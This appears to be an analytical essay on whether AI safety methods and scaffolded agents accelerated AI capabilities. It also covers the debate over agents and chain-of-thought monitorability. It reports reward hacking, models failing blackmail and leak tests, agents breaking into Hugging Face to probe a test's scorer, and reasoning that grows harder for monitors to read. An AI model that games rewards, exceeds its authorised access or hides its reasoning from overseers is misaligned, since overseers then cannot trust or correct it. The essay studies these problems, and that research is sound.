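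In May 2022, a group at Google published least-to-most prompting, which asks a model to list simpler subquestions and answer them in order. On a test of following unfamiliar combinations of commands, a Codex model scored 99% with this method and 16% with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. The method was meant to improve performance, and there is no evidence that it depended on Ought's work.

The safety researchers had the idea earlier but lacked models that could use it. Christiano had expected decomposition and debate between models to start working with Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, and says he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. He considers this the best argument that his work mattered little. If the methods that build on RLHF needed much larger models, safety researchers could have worked on something else while others developed RLHF.

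### Critiques and AI feedback

In 2022, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write criticisms of summaries, and raters who saw the criticisms found about 50% more flaws. They wanted to help people supervise models whose mistakes they would otherwise miss. The largest models could also use their own criticisms to write better summaries, while small ones could not, so this gain depended on scale, as it does with chain-of-thought prompting.

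Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues in December 2022, replaced some of the human judges with a model. The model criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers according to a short list of written principles, and developers fine-tuned it on the rewritten answers. A model then compared pairs of answers by the same principles, and developers trained the reward model on its choices. Raters found the resulting model less harmful than one trained by ordinary RLHF at the same level of helpfulness. It was also more useful because it explained its objections instead of giving evasive replies, though it remained somewhat less helpful than a model trained only to help.

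The method probably had a larger effect on capability by reducing the cost of labels. Google researchers reported in 2023 that reinforcement learning from AI feedback did about as well as RLHF on summaries. Raters preferred its outputs to a supervised model's 71% of the time, compared with 73% for RLHF. Human labels are slow and expensive, so every developer had a reason to try AI feedback once models could judge outputs well enough. Without the original work, a delay of more than a year seems unlikely.

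### Steering the network towards truth

A model's internal state can contain the right answer even when its text is wrong. Li, Patel and colleagues exploited this in *Inference-Time Intervention*, published in June 2023. They recorded the outputs of the network's attention heads, the units in each layer that fetch information from earlier positions, while the model read true and false answers. For each head they trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart, and they kept the few dozen heads where it worked best. Whenever the model wrote a token, they changed those heads' outputs from *x* to

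*x* + α σ θ.

θ is the direction that separates true answers from false ones in that head, σ is how much the head's output normally varies along that direction, and α sets the strength of the shift. The method leaves the weights unchanged and adds negligible computation.

Inference-time intervention, which needed only a few hundred labelled examples, raised the share of answers that were both true and informative on TruthfulQA from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca, an open model trained to follow instructions. Applying it more strongly made the model more truthful but less useful, because it began to decline to answer. On other sets of factual questions, the gains were a few percentage points.

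This method is pure elicitation, and it hardly affected the pace of AI progress. Ordinary post-training also makes models more accurate, so developers had little need for a separate technique that improves answers to one kind of question. The commercial models of 2024 would probably have been no worse without this method.

### A dataset of visible thoughts

In November 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long worked on AI alignment, announced the Visible Thoughts Project. MIRI (2021) proposed training a model to write out its thoughts while it ran a text adventure in the style of AI Dungeon. People could then read how it planned the story, and change a thought to see whether the story changed too. MIRI hypothesized that this would make language models more understandable, "and perhaps also more capable, though this is not the goal".

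Under the plan, human authors would write down their thoughts as they ran a game. Each run would have 1,000 steps, with about 250 words of thoughts per step. Including the story, a run would total 300,000 words and take about two months of skilled writing. MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first ten runs and $1 million for a further hundred. It thought the plan would need a model of roughly GPT-3's ability, and that even GPT-3 might fail to use the data.

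MIRI handled the risk of raising capability differently from OpenAI. Its policy was to try such projects privately first, and only when the benefit to alignment outweighed the likely gain in capability. A private attempt in mid-2021 went too slowly. By November others were publishing similar work, and MIRI judged the possible gains modest, so it went public. The secrecy did not delay similar work by others, since Nye and colleagues' scratchpad paper came out the same month and Wei and colleagues' paper followed two months later.

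The project closed in May 2024. Harlan (2024) recalls in *MIRI's May 2024 Newsletter* that MIRI had considered it a long shot but relatively promising, and had hoped the bounty would attract someone who could build an organisation around the dataset. By then the project's main premise, that models would need large numbers of human-written thoughts, was becoming less plausible. DeepSeek later used only a few thousand readable examples to start R1's training and relied on reinforcement learning for most of the rest.

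### Measuring the overlap

Ren and colleagues tested how closely scores on safety benchmarks follow general ability. They ran 26 chat models on twelve ordinary benchmarks, such as MMLU and GSM8K, and took as each model's capabilities score the single combination of scores that varied most across the models. It accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capabilities score and each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means that the two put the models in the same order, and −100% means the reverse order.

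For comparison, ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. They scored every safety test so that higher meant safer:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people like | 78.7% |
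| GPQA | Science questions used in research on supervising AI | 77.7% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the text gives no answer | −37.3% |
| GCG | Resisting automatically generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks rose with capability. These benchmarks mostly test whether a model knows or does something well, while those whose scores fell mostly test what a model should decline to do or should not know. This pattern agrees with the account of the overlap above, but Ren and colleagues warn against predicting correlations from verbal arguments, and found several cases where plausible arguments supported opposite predictions. Sycophancy got worse with capability in base models too, so human feedback can't be its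 only cause.

The Brier score, a common test of whether a model's confidence is justified, also rewards accuracy, so it can hide the difference between better calibration and higher accuracy. It is the average squared gap between the model's stated probability and the outcome, and lower is better. A model that is right 90% of the time and always gives 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 60% of the time and always gives 60%. But the first scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the second 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the more accurate model appears better calibrated. The Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

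Ren and colleagues' correlations show only that larger models do better on a safety test, which is less than people often take from them. Whether a safety method such as RLHF or step-by-step feedback makes a model more capable is a separate question. A method that doubles TruthfulQA scores in one fixed model, as Inference-Time Intervention did, may still make that model more truthful. Ren and colleagues accept that holding the model constant would help, but say researchers have a poor record of keeping to such rules. They name Google DeepMind as a developer that reported a version of BBQ as a safety metric even though it works mainly as a reading test and its scores correlate with capability at 76.8%.

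That mistake was still common two years later. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests, yet BBQ was often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety property often agreed only weakly. Two bias tests may therefore give opposite results on whether a method improved safety, so a single correlation for a whole area of safety means little.

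Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found the same instability in tests of agents. In a benchmark called R-Judge, models judge whether records of agent behaviour are unsafe, and 52.7% of the records are. The main score, F1, combines how many unsafe records a model catches with how often its warnings are right, so a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69. That beat five of 21 real models, all of which could tell the records apart to some degree. F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge. The share of harmless records a model correctly cleared had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU, down from 0.85 when the researchers had tested only nine models. Ren and colleagues tested 26 models, and their smaller correlations may be similarly fragile.

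Wang and colleagues also found that models with more knowledge did better at customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were less likely to avoid blackmail and leaking in invented scenarios (−0.44).

### Work that added nothing or took something away

If safety methods raised capability by drawing out ability that models already had but weren't using, then methods that train models to refuse, contain them or keep them ignorant of certain subjects should reduce capability or leave it unchanged. Several cases fit this prediction.

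- Redwood Research, a nonprofit, trained a filter in 2022 to stop a story-writing model from describing injuries. Adversarial training doubled the time that contractors using a search tool needed to find a failure, from 13 to 26 minutes, and left ordinary performance unchanged.
- Researchers behind the WMDP benchmark made an open model forget hazardous biology in 2024. Its score on those questions fell from about 64% to 31%, where guessing gets 25%, and its MMLU score fell by about a point.
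- Anthropic's classifiers against jailbreaks cut the success rate of a set of attacks from 86% to 4.4% in early 2025. They raised the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and made it refuse slightly more ordinary requests.

Decomposition can also reduce accuracy. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* reports that splitting questions into subquestions made a model's written reasoning reflect more faithfully how it reached its answers. But accuracy only sometimes approached that of ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, so a developer who cared only about scores would have kept using chain of thought.

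The effect of a safety method on capability can depend on the size of the model, so results from small models may not hold for larger ones. When Anthropic trained assistants with RLHF in early 2022, its small models got worse at standard language benchmarks, while its models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt included no worked examples.

### Automated safety research

By 2026 language-model agents could do some of this research themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, had agents propose training methods and data to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and susceptibility to jailbreaks. It told them to improve several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving general capability. The best methods reduced the failures significantly. They also worked on a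 benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in longer conversations designed to expose bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The paper compares the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to devise a method. The agents' best methods did better than the researchers', and giving the agents the researchers' ideas as a starting point did not improve their results. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers had only one attempt at proposing a method.

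The methods are closer to the counter-examples than to RLHF, because preserving capability was part of the target. The risk of overlap comes from the agents, since a system that can search for training methods that raise a safety score can also search for ones that raise a mathematics score, and a developer has a stronger commercial reason to use it that way. That incentive also makes safety researchers unlikely to be the ones who create such agents. By 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both working to automate AI research in general.

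*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) doubts that success on measurable failures will extend to the rest of alignment research. It argues that many alignment tasks are vague and their results hard to check, so agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then believe a model was safe when it wasn't, even if no agent tried to sabotage the research. The ten failures in the Anthropic Fellows' experiment avoid this problem because public benchmarks already measure them. Most capability improvements are also easy to measure with benchmarks, so automation may speed up capability research more than the safety research that is hardest to check.

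## Whether capability from scaffolded agents is safer than capability from scale

If developers can reach a given level of ability with either a modest model in a good scaffold or a much larger model, the first way may be safer. Christiano argued this in 2023 in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, had asked him to write it while deciding how much to publish about the agents it tested. Publishing would help others build better agents, so the decision depended partly on whether better agents are a bad thing.

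### Christiano's case for agents

Christiano had programs like AutoGPT in mind. He compared them with what he called black-box optimisation, in which training adjusts one large network until it gets results and nobody knows how it does so. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent divides a task into parts that people understand, and the parts exchange information in forms that people designed. People can therefore see what the agent is doing and why, and can intervene at many points.
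2. A better scaffold gives a weaker model the ability of a stronger one. AI that is good enough to help with safety research, or to make governments act, would then arrive with a smaller network inside it.
3. A smaller network is less likely to be deceptively aligned, which means behaving well in training while pursuing some other goal. Christiano ties this risk to the complexity of the network that training optimises as a whole.
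4. At every step, the model proposes something that it predicts a person would rate highly, given the goal. Even the models of 2023 would avoid a sub-plan that people found unacceptable.
5. Nobody has to turn the goal into a number. A system trained to maximise a number may learn reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the designers wanted.
6. At a fixed level of ability, then, relying more on agents and less on larger models is safer.

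He also had a longer-term hope for agents. A model gives better answers when it writes out its steps and splits up its tasks than when it answers at once, so a developer could train it to give those better answers directly, put the improved model back into the scaffold, and repeat. In the discussion below the post, Christiano proposed rewarding each action according to an overseer's opinion of it, and never according to its consequences. He thought this was about as safe as imitating people and more likely to keep up with competitors.

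He tentatively guessed that improving agents does more good than harm, but he would hesitate to speed them up deliberately and strongly discouraged anyone from doing so for the sake of safety. He thought companies were already looking for such improvements, so a safety researcher could add little, and that better agents would attract money to AI in general and leave less time to prepare. He accepted that agents might bring new dangers as large as the familiar ones. His argument only had to support the narrower conclusion that publishing what agents can do is worthwhile even if some readers build slightly better ones. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from the acceleration.

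### A stronger claim from two philosophers

In the same year, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini claimed in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that language agents cut the chance of losing control of AGI by about a factor of ten. These agents keep their goals, beliefs and plans as sentences in a file. The paper's main example is a simulated town called Smallville, where each character records what it observes, draws general conclusions from the record and plans its day.

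They compare such agents with systems that learn by reinforcement from a numerical reward, and argue that agents ease three problems:

- The reward may be wrong. Researchers once rewarded a system for the height of a red Lego brick's underside, hoping it would stack the brick on a blue one. It flipped the red brick over. A language agent receives the instruction in English, and its model knows that flipping a brick isn't stacking it.
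- The system may learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. One system learned to open chests with keys in a place with many chests and few keys. Moved to a place with many keys and few chests, it collected keys for their own sake. An agent whose file contains the goal "open chests" would collect only the keys it needs.
- People can't read a neural network's reasons, but they can read an agent's file.

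To show what this could mean for risk, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from four probabilities that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published in 2021. Each is conditional on AGI existing and on the statements above it being true.

| Statement | Carlsmith | Large reductions | Smaller reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI that performs as well | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
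| Some systems meet inputs that lead them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| They go on to disempower humanity permanently | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Product | about 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

The large reductions cut the risk about 200-fold and the smaller ones about fivefold. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini offer both as illustrations, and the sizes are their judgements, not experimental results. The reductions also include their expectation that developers will choose agents of this kind. Yum objected that work on alignment can make AI more useful to people who intend harm, and Kirk-Giannini later replied that the claim concerns only loss of control.

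One objection is that the model inside the agent might have goals of its own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that nobody tells the model its outputs are steering an agent, and that its weights don't change while the agent runs. To follow a secret plan, it would have to write the plan into the agent's memory, where people could read it. Their reply was a fair description of AutoGPT, but by 2026 developers were training models inside agent software, so a model could learn a great deal about the loop it runs in. OpenAI's scaffold for GPT-6 Astra also carried reasoning from one request to the next in a form that outside testers couldn't read.

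Their advice is more cautious than the paper's title. They don't recommend making agents more capable, and say that avoiding agents altogether may be safer. They claim that money already going into AI agents should go to language agents, and suggest that the safest way to improve these may be to add memory and tools around a model no better at reasoning than GPT-4.

### The same ability or the same model

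Christiano's conclusion depends on the condition "at a fixed level of capability". Suppose a scaffold improves capability as much as ten times more training compute would. A developer that needs a certain level of capability can then reach it with a model trained on a tenth of the compute, and steps 2 and 3 of the argument apply. If the developer instead puts the scaffold around the largest model it can afford, the model is no safer, and the whole system can do more harm.

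Developers have mostly added scaffolds to newer models instead of using scaffolds as a substitute for scaling. The best results on ARC-AGI-3 came from the newest models in good scaffolds, and no leading company stopped at GPT-4 to work on memory and tools. The safety gain from choosing scaffolds over scale is therefore mostly hypothetical, unless a law or agreement limits the size of models. Scaffolds would then be the main way to gain capability, and it would matter a great deal whether capability gained that way is easier to supervise.

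The argument has some force even without a limit. If companies stop at the first system that can do a valuable job, better scaffolds let them build it with a weaker model. But competition gives them little reason to stop there.

### What a day now costs later

Christiano's second argument is about timing, and it would hold even if agents were no safer than other AI. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they were spending only millions on agents, he thought, a small further investment could suddenly make AI much more capable. Working on agents early would use up the easy improvements while models were still weak, so fewer would be left by the time AI is dangerous.

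He guessed that speeding AI up by one day now, by improving agents, would slow it down by half a day later. Suppose powerful AI would otherwise arrive in exactly five years. Better agents bring today's progress forward by a day, but later progress is slower because researchers have already made the easy gains, so powerful AI arrives only half a day early. The world loses one day of preparation at today's level of ability and gains half a day at a higher level.

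Days are worth more later, in his view, because more people work on the risks once AI is visibly dangerous, and they can study real failures instead of imagined ones. He put a day in that period at about twice the value of a day now. If *r* is the number of days given back and *v* the value of a later day, the net effect, measured in present days, is

*r* × *v* − 1.

With *r* = 0.5 and *v* = 2, this is zero. Christiano was sympathetic to any *r* from 0 to 0.9, and over that range the sign changes:

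| Days given back (*r*) | Later day worth the same | Later day worth twice as much | Later day worth four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | +0.5 | +2 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

The break-even point is *r* = 1/*v*. The last column is there because Christiano expected the value of a day for policy work to double several more times. If a later day is worth no more than a present one, speeding up agents does harm at every value in his range.

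He observes that speeding up every part of AI by one day must bring powerful AI forward by exactly one day, so *r* must average zero over all kinds of progress. Fields with little investment have a positive *r*, because they can expand easily later, and fields with heavy investment have a negative one. He places software above zero and computer chips well below it. As an extreme case, he imagines GPT-4 being trained in 2012 for $250 million, on more and worse computers. He thinks the world would have been safer, because the next step up would have been extremely expensive.

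The same observation weakens the argument for later years. Agents were neglected in early 2023, but by 2026 every leading developer was training models to act as agents. By Christiano's rule, *r* has probably fallen well below 0.5. At *r* = 0.2 and *v* = 2, each day of acceleration causes a net loss of 0.6 days.

The history of reasoning models is some evidence for this mechanism. For more than two years after STaR, developers put little compute into training on successful chains of thought. They then scaled it up within about a year, and scores rose quickly. Christiano wanted to avoid this pattern, in which an easy gain goes mostly unused while models are weak and then arrives suddenly when they are stronger.

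Christiano's opponents in the discussion thought the effect might be the opposite. People who build agents now learn how to build them, so the next model goes straight into a mature scaffold. Christiano had heard this argument from momentum and doubted it, but he admitted that the matter isn't straightforward. He didn't offer a measurement of *r*, and it's hard to see how anyone could measure it.

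### Habryka's objection

Habryka replied that Christiano was describing a kind of agent that hardly existed. He said AutoGPT split up its tasks in a way people could follow, and it didn't work. He knew of no fair example in which splitting a task among separate calls to a model beat a good prompt, though he accepted Voyager, the Minecraft agent, as one when another participant mentioned it.

He also doubted that such an agent's steps really imitate human judgement. Training with human feedback gives a model a messy mixture of aims, including flattery, and because it rewards short answers, it pushes planning out of the text and into the network. When he used OpenAI's Codex for programming, it produced whole solutions at once, which seemed alien to him as a programmer.

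Habryka's main point was that the fastest way to build agents would be to train them end to end, rewarding a model for the final result of a long task in a complicated environment, possibly one resembling a game. This training would not reward keeping the readable structure that Christiano's argument depends on. Habryka considered it one of the worst ways for AI to develop, and suggested that Christiano support only agents that keep tasks divided into parts and are not trained end to end.

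Christiano answered that models were getting their best results by exploiting forms that people can read, such as chains of thought and tools built for human users. He was happy to bet that this would continue, and made several predictions:

- The gaps between an immediate answer, an answer with written steps and an answer with tools would keep widening.
- End-to-end training would make "at most marginal differences", probably smaller than those from RLHF.
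- Models trained that way would still use steps that people could follow, at least on the surface.
- There was about a 50% chance that splitting a task among calls that don't see each other's work would help as much as chain of thought had.

Habryka predicted that chains of thought would reflect a model's real reasoning less and less as models improved. Christiano agreed for questions of any fixed difficulty, because a better model can answer more of them without writing anything down. He expected that models would still need written steps for the hardest questions they could answer.

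He also revised the post to separate progress in understanding scaffolds and prompts, which he thought was safe, from better ways of training an agent as a whole, which he did not claim were safe. In doing so he conceded a good part of Habryka's point, since the safety argument then covers agents only while scaffolds remain the main source of their ability.

### A darker view of the same overhang

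The LessWrong post on overhang mentioned in the first section starts from much the same belief as Christiano's, that existing models can do more than anyone has got out of them. Its author, who had studied open models at Conjecture, argues that people discovered most of GPT-3's known abilities after its release, and that companies now move on to the next model before they understand the current one. The author imagines a world in which a company starts on a new generation only when it is confident that it has got everything out of the last.

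Christiano treats the overhang as a reason to work on agents early and publish the results, while the post treats it as a reason to distrust safety plans that depend on tests. If a government limits ability, a model that tests at the limit may already be able to go well past it with techniques that nobody has tried. The author also sees no harmless way to study the overhang, because even research on its size would probably produce methods that make newer models more capable.

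Several replies disputed the size of the overhang. One participant thought it had shrunk or stayed level since GPT-4, because large-scale reinforcement learning already gets a model to use most of its capability, at least on tasks like those in training. They added that spending far more on inference might preview the models of 6 to 12 months later, but would be too expensive to be practical. Another answered that an overhang isn't smaller just because nobody has found it.

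Christiano said that if existing models could already transform the economy with the right scaffold, the most important thing would be to notice this and slow progress past GPT-4. Both sides would then hold back larger models, but they would still disagree about whether to search for the right scaffold in public. Christiano's answer depends on his belief that policymakers learn more from published results than developers do.

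### How the predictions fared

Christiano wrote in 2023 that agents might reach human-level usefulness before anyone saw serious reward hacking, but reward hacking came first. By July 2025, researchers had seen models exploit flaws in their reward functions, sometimes with phrases such as "Let's hack" in their chains of thought. The best general agents were then still well behind people on GAIA.

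A far more serious case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. They were pursuing a score by means their designers never intended, which step 5 was supposed to rule out.

The failure doesn't refute step 5 as Christiano stated it, because he assumed agents with no measurable goal, whereas the models of 2025 and 2026 had learned from millions of attempts at problems with checkable answers. His assumption turned out to be false because developers found that training on measurable goals works, as Habryka had warned in the replies.

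For the same reason, Christiano's guess about end-to-end training is the most clearly wrong. DeepSeek and Epoch AI measured much more than marginal gains from reinforcement learning on reasoning.

His forecast about written steps was more accurate. The gap between answering at once and answering at length grew enormously because the training he had underrated taught models to use very long chains of thought well. Tools also helped, as the log file and the Python shell did on ARC-AGI-3. The 50% forecast about splitting up tasks remains open. Sub-agents are common in 2026 software, but in the tests at Duke University they added little to a simple log.

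Habryka correctly predicted the training but was too pessimistic about its first results. The reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 wrote out most of their reasoning in words that people could follow, as Christiano had expected. That readability was a by-product of the training, and no developer had ensured it.

### Whether people can still read the reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025), written by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, METR, the AI Security Institute and other organisations, describes this readability as an opportunity that developers might lose. It proposes that developers use an automated monitor to read a model's chain of thought and flag signs of intended misbehaviour. The developer can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or have somebody look more closely. Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever,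 John Schulman and Samuel Bowman endorsed the paper, though all the contributors spoke for themselves, not their employers.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a chain of thought might reveal what a model is doing. The first is necessity, which means that the model has to use the text to work through a long enough argument because of the limit on sequential computation described earlier. The second is propensity, meaning that a model often writes down its reasoning even when it doesn't need to. Necessity is the better protection because it doesn't depend on the model's tendencies, but it applies only to tasks that are hard for that model.

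Reasoning models have an advantage here. RLHF rewards a chatbot's whole reply, including any steps it writes, for looking helpful and harmless. Developers usually reward a reasoning model only for its final answer, so nothing directly trains its chain of thought to look harmless. The chain of thought may therefore contain things that the developer has trained the model to keep out of its answers.

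This gives a different defence of elicitation from Christiano's. His agents are readable because people designed the parts. A reasoning model is readable because it learned to write by imitating people and nobody has since trained the habit away. Korbak and colleagues list several developments that could do so:

- Much more reinforcement learning on results could make chains drift away from ordinary English, since the reward doesn't depend on whether people can read them.
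- Rewarding the steps themselves, for being short or looking reasonable, could make them a worse guide to how the model reached its answer.
- Rewarding only the final answer for its appearance could also affect the chain, because the same weights produce both.
- New kinds of network could do long reasoning internally, without writing any of it down.

Rewarding a model's steps creates a problem for both Christiano's plan and the safety work on step-by-step feedback. Christiano wanted an overseer to judge each action instead of its results, which removes one motive for reward hacking. But this also gives the model a reason to write steps that please the overseer. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and leave it open, since supervising the steps might improve a model's behaviour enough to justify making them somewhat less readable.

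They also warn against trusting a chain of thought just because it looks harmless. Some harmful actions need little reasoning, and the important part of the calculation can happen inside the network without appearing in the chain. Finding suspicious reasoning is therefore much stronger evidence of a problem than finding none is of safety. Even an imprecise monitor can be useful when the agent can easily try again. If the monitor wrongly flags 5% of harmless actions, and its errors on separate attempts are independent, only 0.25% of harmless actions will be flagged on both the first attempt and a rerun.

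The agents' chains of thought helped investigators understand the attack on Hugging Face, but didn't prevent it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led one of the outside investigations, said his team's work would have been much harder without the transcripts of the agents' reasoning, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar cómo* (2026).

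Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure how readable chains of thought are, publish the results with each model and consider them in training. A developer might, for example, release an earlier version of a model if later training has made its chain of thought harder to follow. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers an easy-to-run measure, in which another language model grades chains of thought for legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer, which even a clear chain of thought can omit.

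After OpenAI introduced o1, one participant in a LessWrong discussion ranked four kinds of system from safest to most dangerous:

1. a lightly trained model with a large scaffold;
2. a model trained to write long chains, with measures to keep them honest;
3. the same without such measures, so that the chains turn into a private shorthand;
4. a model that reasons internally and writes nothing.

He expected capability to run in the opposite order, and he expected companies to move down the list, explaining at each stage why this was fine. Christiano's agents are of the first kind, and the reasoning models of 2025 fell somewhere between the second and third.

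In September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier models. TVN24's *Modele AI coraz trudniej monitorować* reports that OpenAI said it had not intended this change. The card for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reports a further decline in some tests, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

OpenAI's researchers have also studied why chains of thought became less revealing between GPT-5 and Astra. Inc. Russia reports that they found newer models can solve more hard problems without writing out the intermediate steps, and that they attribute this partly to network design, training methods and efforts to save compute. Earlier OpenAI research found that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model that writes little. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more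 compute for each answer.

That result supports the second step of Christiano's argument, since the same ability is available from a weaker model whose work people can read. It also explains why developers may not choose the weaker model. By the earlier break-even calculation, a larger model soon uses less compute overall at the leading companies' scale.
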